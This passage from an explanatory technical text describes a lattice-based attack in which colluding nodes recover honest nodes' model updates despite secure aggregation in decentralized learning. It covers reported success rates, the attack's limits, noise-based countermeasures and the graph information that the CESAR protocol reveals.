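| D | 21 | 6 |

For both parameters, A + B + C equals 2 × D. If a relation like this held across thousands of parameters, it would almost certainly come from the way the sums overlap, and each hidden model would then have to cancel out of it separately.

For each hidden node, the colluding nodes can write four digits, one for each of the sums of A, B, C and D in that order, with 1 if the sum contains the node and 0 if it does not. The first three digits must add up to twice the fourth, so the only possibilities apart from 0000 are 1011, 1101 and 0111. The colluding nodes then know that one hidden model is in the sums of A, C and D, another in those of A, B and D, and the last in those of B, C and D. Solving the equations gives the hidden models (5, 2), (7, 0) and (9, 4).

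Cryptographers call this the hidden subset sum problem, and its version with unequal weights the hidden linear combination problem. Real sums contain huge numbers that wrap around, so nobody could spot the relation by eye, and the attack uses lattice reduction instead. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors, and reduction algorithms search it for short vectors. The relation (1, 1, 1, −2) is one such short vector, and so are the lists of digits that the attack looks for next.

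The attack's running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden nodes in theory, but sparse graphs keep that number small in practice. Yu and colleagues first remove colluding nodes that have no honest neighbours, then solve the cases with only one honest neighbour. The remaining nodes usually split into separate groups. Even in networks of 100 or 200 nodes, most groups had no more than about ten nodes, and attacking a ten-node group took less than a second on a personal computer.

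Within a group, full recovery requires at least as many colluding nodes as honest ones, and the colluding nodes must receive different sums. On a complete graph with equal weights, every colluding node gets the same sum, so the attack fails however many nodes collude.

### How often the lattice attack works

Yu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting, on random groups with an average of four links per node. The table shows how often the attack's candidate list contained the true weights of all honest nodes, with the average number of candidates in brackets.

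| Nodes in the group | Colluding nodes | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 90% (12) | 98% (1,497) |
| 10 | 8 | 100% (3) | 100% (18) |
| 20 | 14 | 98% (24) | 72% (4,053) |
| 20 | 16 | 100% (8) | 97% (328) |
| 40 | 24 | 44% (9,183) | Not reported |
| 40 | 32 | 97% (56) | Not reported |

Even when the percentage is high, the attacker still has to pick the right combination of candidates. It can rule some out because the weights in each row of the mixing matrix must add up to one, and more if it knows its own neighbours. Yu and colleagues report how many combinations remained for ten groups of ten nodes with unequal weights. When six colluding nodes knew their neighbours, between 1 and 100 combinations remained in the nine groups where the attack found the true weights. With seven colluding nodes, only one combination remained in seven of nine groups. When six colluding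 nodes knew neither who their neighbours were nor how many they had, at least 22,000 combinations remained, and in one group more than 11 million.

Wrong combinations can still leak data, because they may be right about some nodes. Yu and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images, shopping records and tweets, in groups of ten nodes, six of them colluding, where each honest node trained on a single record. With the correct weights, the attack recovered the honest nodes' updates almost perfectly. The tweets were used to train a logistic regression, and the updates revealed each tweet's exact numerical representation. One tweet came back word for word ("Where are all the banana slugs?"), while others were garbled because the software that turned the numbers into text was imperfect. One wrong combination still gave the exact representations of two of the four tweets.

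The attack recovered images less clearly. In tests with one to eight images per node, the reconstructions scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The scores were about the same when the attacker used the real update, so the gradient inversion limited image quality, not the lattice attack.

The attack has several limits:

- It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting model. In later rounds, it recovers each honest node's model after training and before averaging, and the attacker cannot tell how much of it is new.
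- It does not always reveal which honest node each model belongs to.
- The sums must be nearly exact. Keeping eight decimal places was enough on all three datasets, but keeping only four ruined the attack.
- About half the nodes must collude. In random graphs, the share of honest nodes that were out of reach in a single round dropped sharply when between 40 and 60 percent of the nodes were colluding.

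The first limit is not very reassuring, because a model after training and before averaging is exactly what plain D-PSGD sends to a neighbour. From the second round on, a successful attack gives the colluding nodes the same opportunities for membership inference as they would have without secure aggregation. A linkability attack could then help them match each model to its owner. The need for so many colluding nodes is more reassuring. Without secure aggregation, a group that makes up half of a sparse network would receive most of the models directly, so the attack shows that the protocol may fail against such a group, but it is little evidence of the risk from a single curious hospital.

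### Noise in the right place

Yu and colleagues tested noise as a countermeasure, using ten nodes that each held 5,000 images. Each node added noise to its own model before the protocol began, but this did not stop the lattice attack. The sums were still exact sums of the noisy models, so the attack recovered those models. Rounding each model before the weighting would fail for the same reason.

Adding noise to the finished sums worked better because it broke the exact relations between them. The standard attack then found none of the true weights. A version designed to tolerate errors found 25 to 50 percent of them, too few to complete the recovery, though Yu and colleagues call this result preliminary.

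A decentralized network has no obvious party to add this noise. The recipient holds the sum, but a curious recipient could ignore any noise it added itself. The senders would have to add it instead, drawing fresh noise for each recipient, much as Zip-DL does. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

This result also affects how nodes should calculate ε. In the earlier example of five averaged values, ε fell from 4.4 to 1.8 because the observer saw only the average. An attack that separates the noisy models removes that benefit, so a federation should report the higher ε if large colluding groups are a concern.

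Removing short cycles would also stop the lattice attack, except where a colluding node has only one honest neighbour. The argument about loose ends holds for any non-zero weights, and colluding nodes that do not know the weights cannot do better than those that know them.

### What the sums and the protocol still reveal

Secure aggregation does not protect the sum itself, even if nobody colludes. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues state that this is outside its scope. On the four-node ring, node 1 can remove its own model from its new average to get the average of its two neighbours' models. A record that left a strong trace in one of them leaves about half that trace in the average, and a membership attack may still find it. A hospital's data profile is exposed in the same way, since an unusual number of infections at one hospital would still affect the average of two. Larger neighbourhoods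 dilute these traces further, but only adding noise gives a guarantee.

The protocol also reveals part of the communication graph. To mask a message to node 1, a node must contact node 1's other neighbours, so in CESAR each node learns its neighbours' neighbours. In a network of 100 nodes with six neighbours each, a node would know up to 36 of the 300 links instead of 6. On the four-node ring, every node would know every link. Yu and colleagues point out that nodes usually need each other's network addresses or public keys to agree on masks, and that certificates often tie these to real identities. Relays or secure hardware could hide the identities, but a recipient might still learn how many nodes contributed.

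In plain D-PSGD, a curious node has to guess whether two of its neighbours are linked by comparing their models, and it may be wrong. CESAR gives the node this information because the node needs it to mask its own messages.
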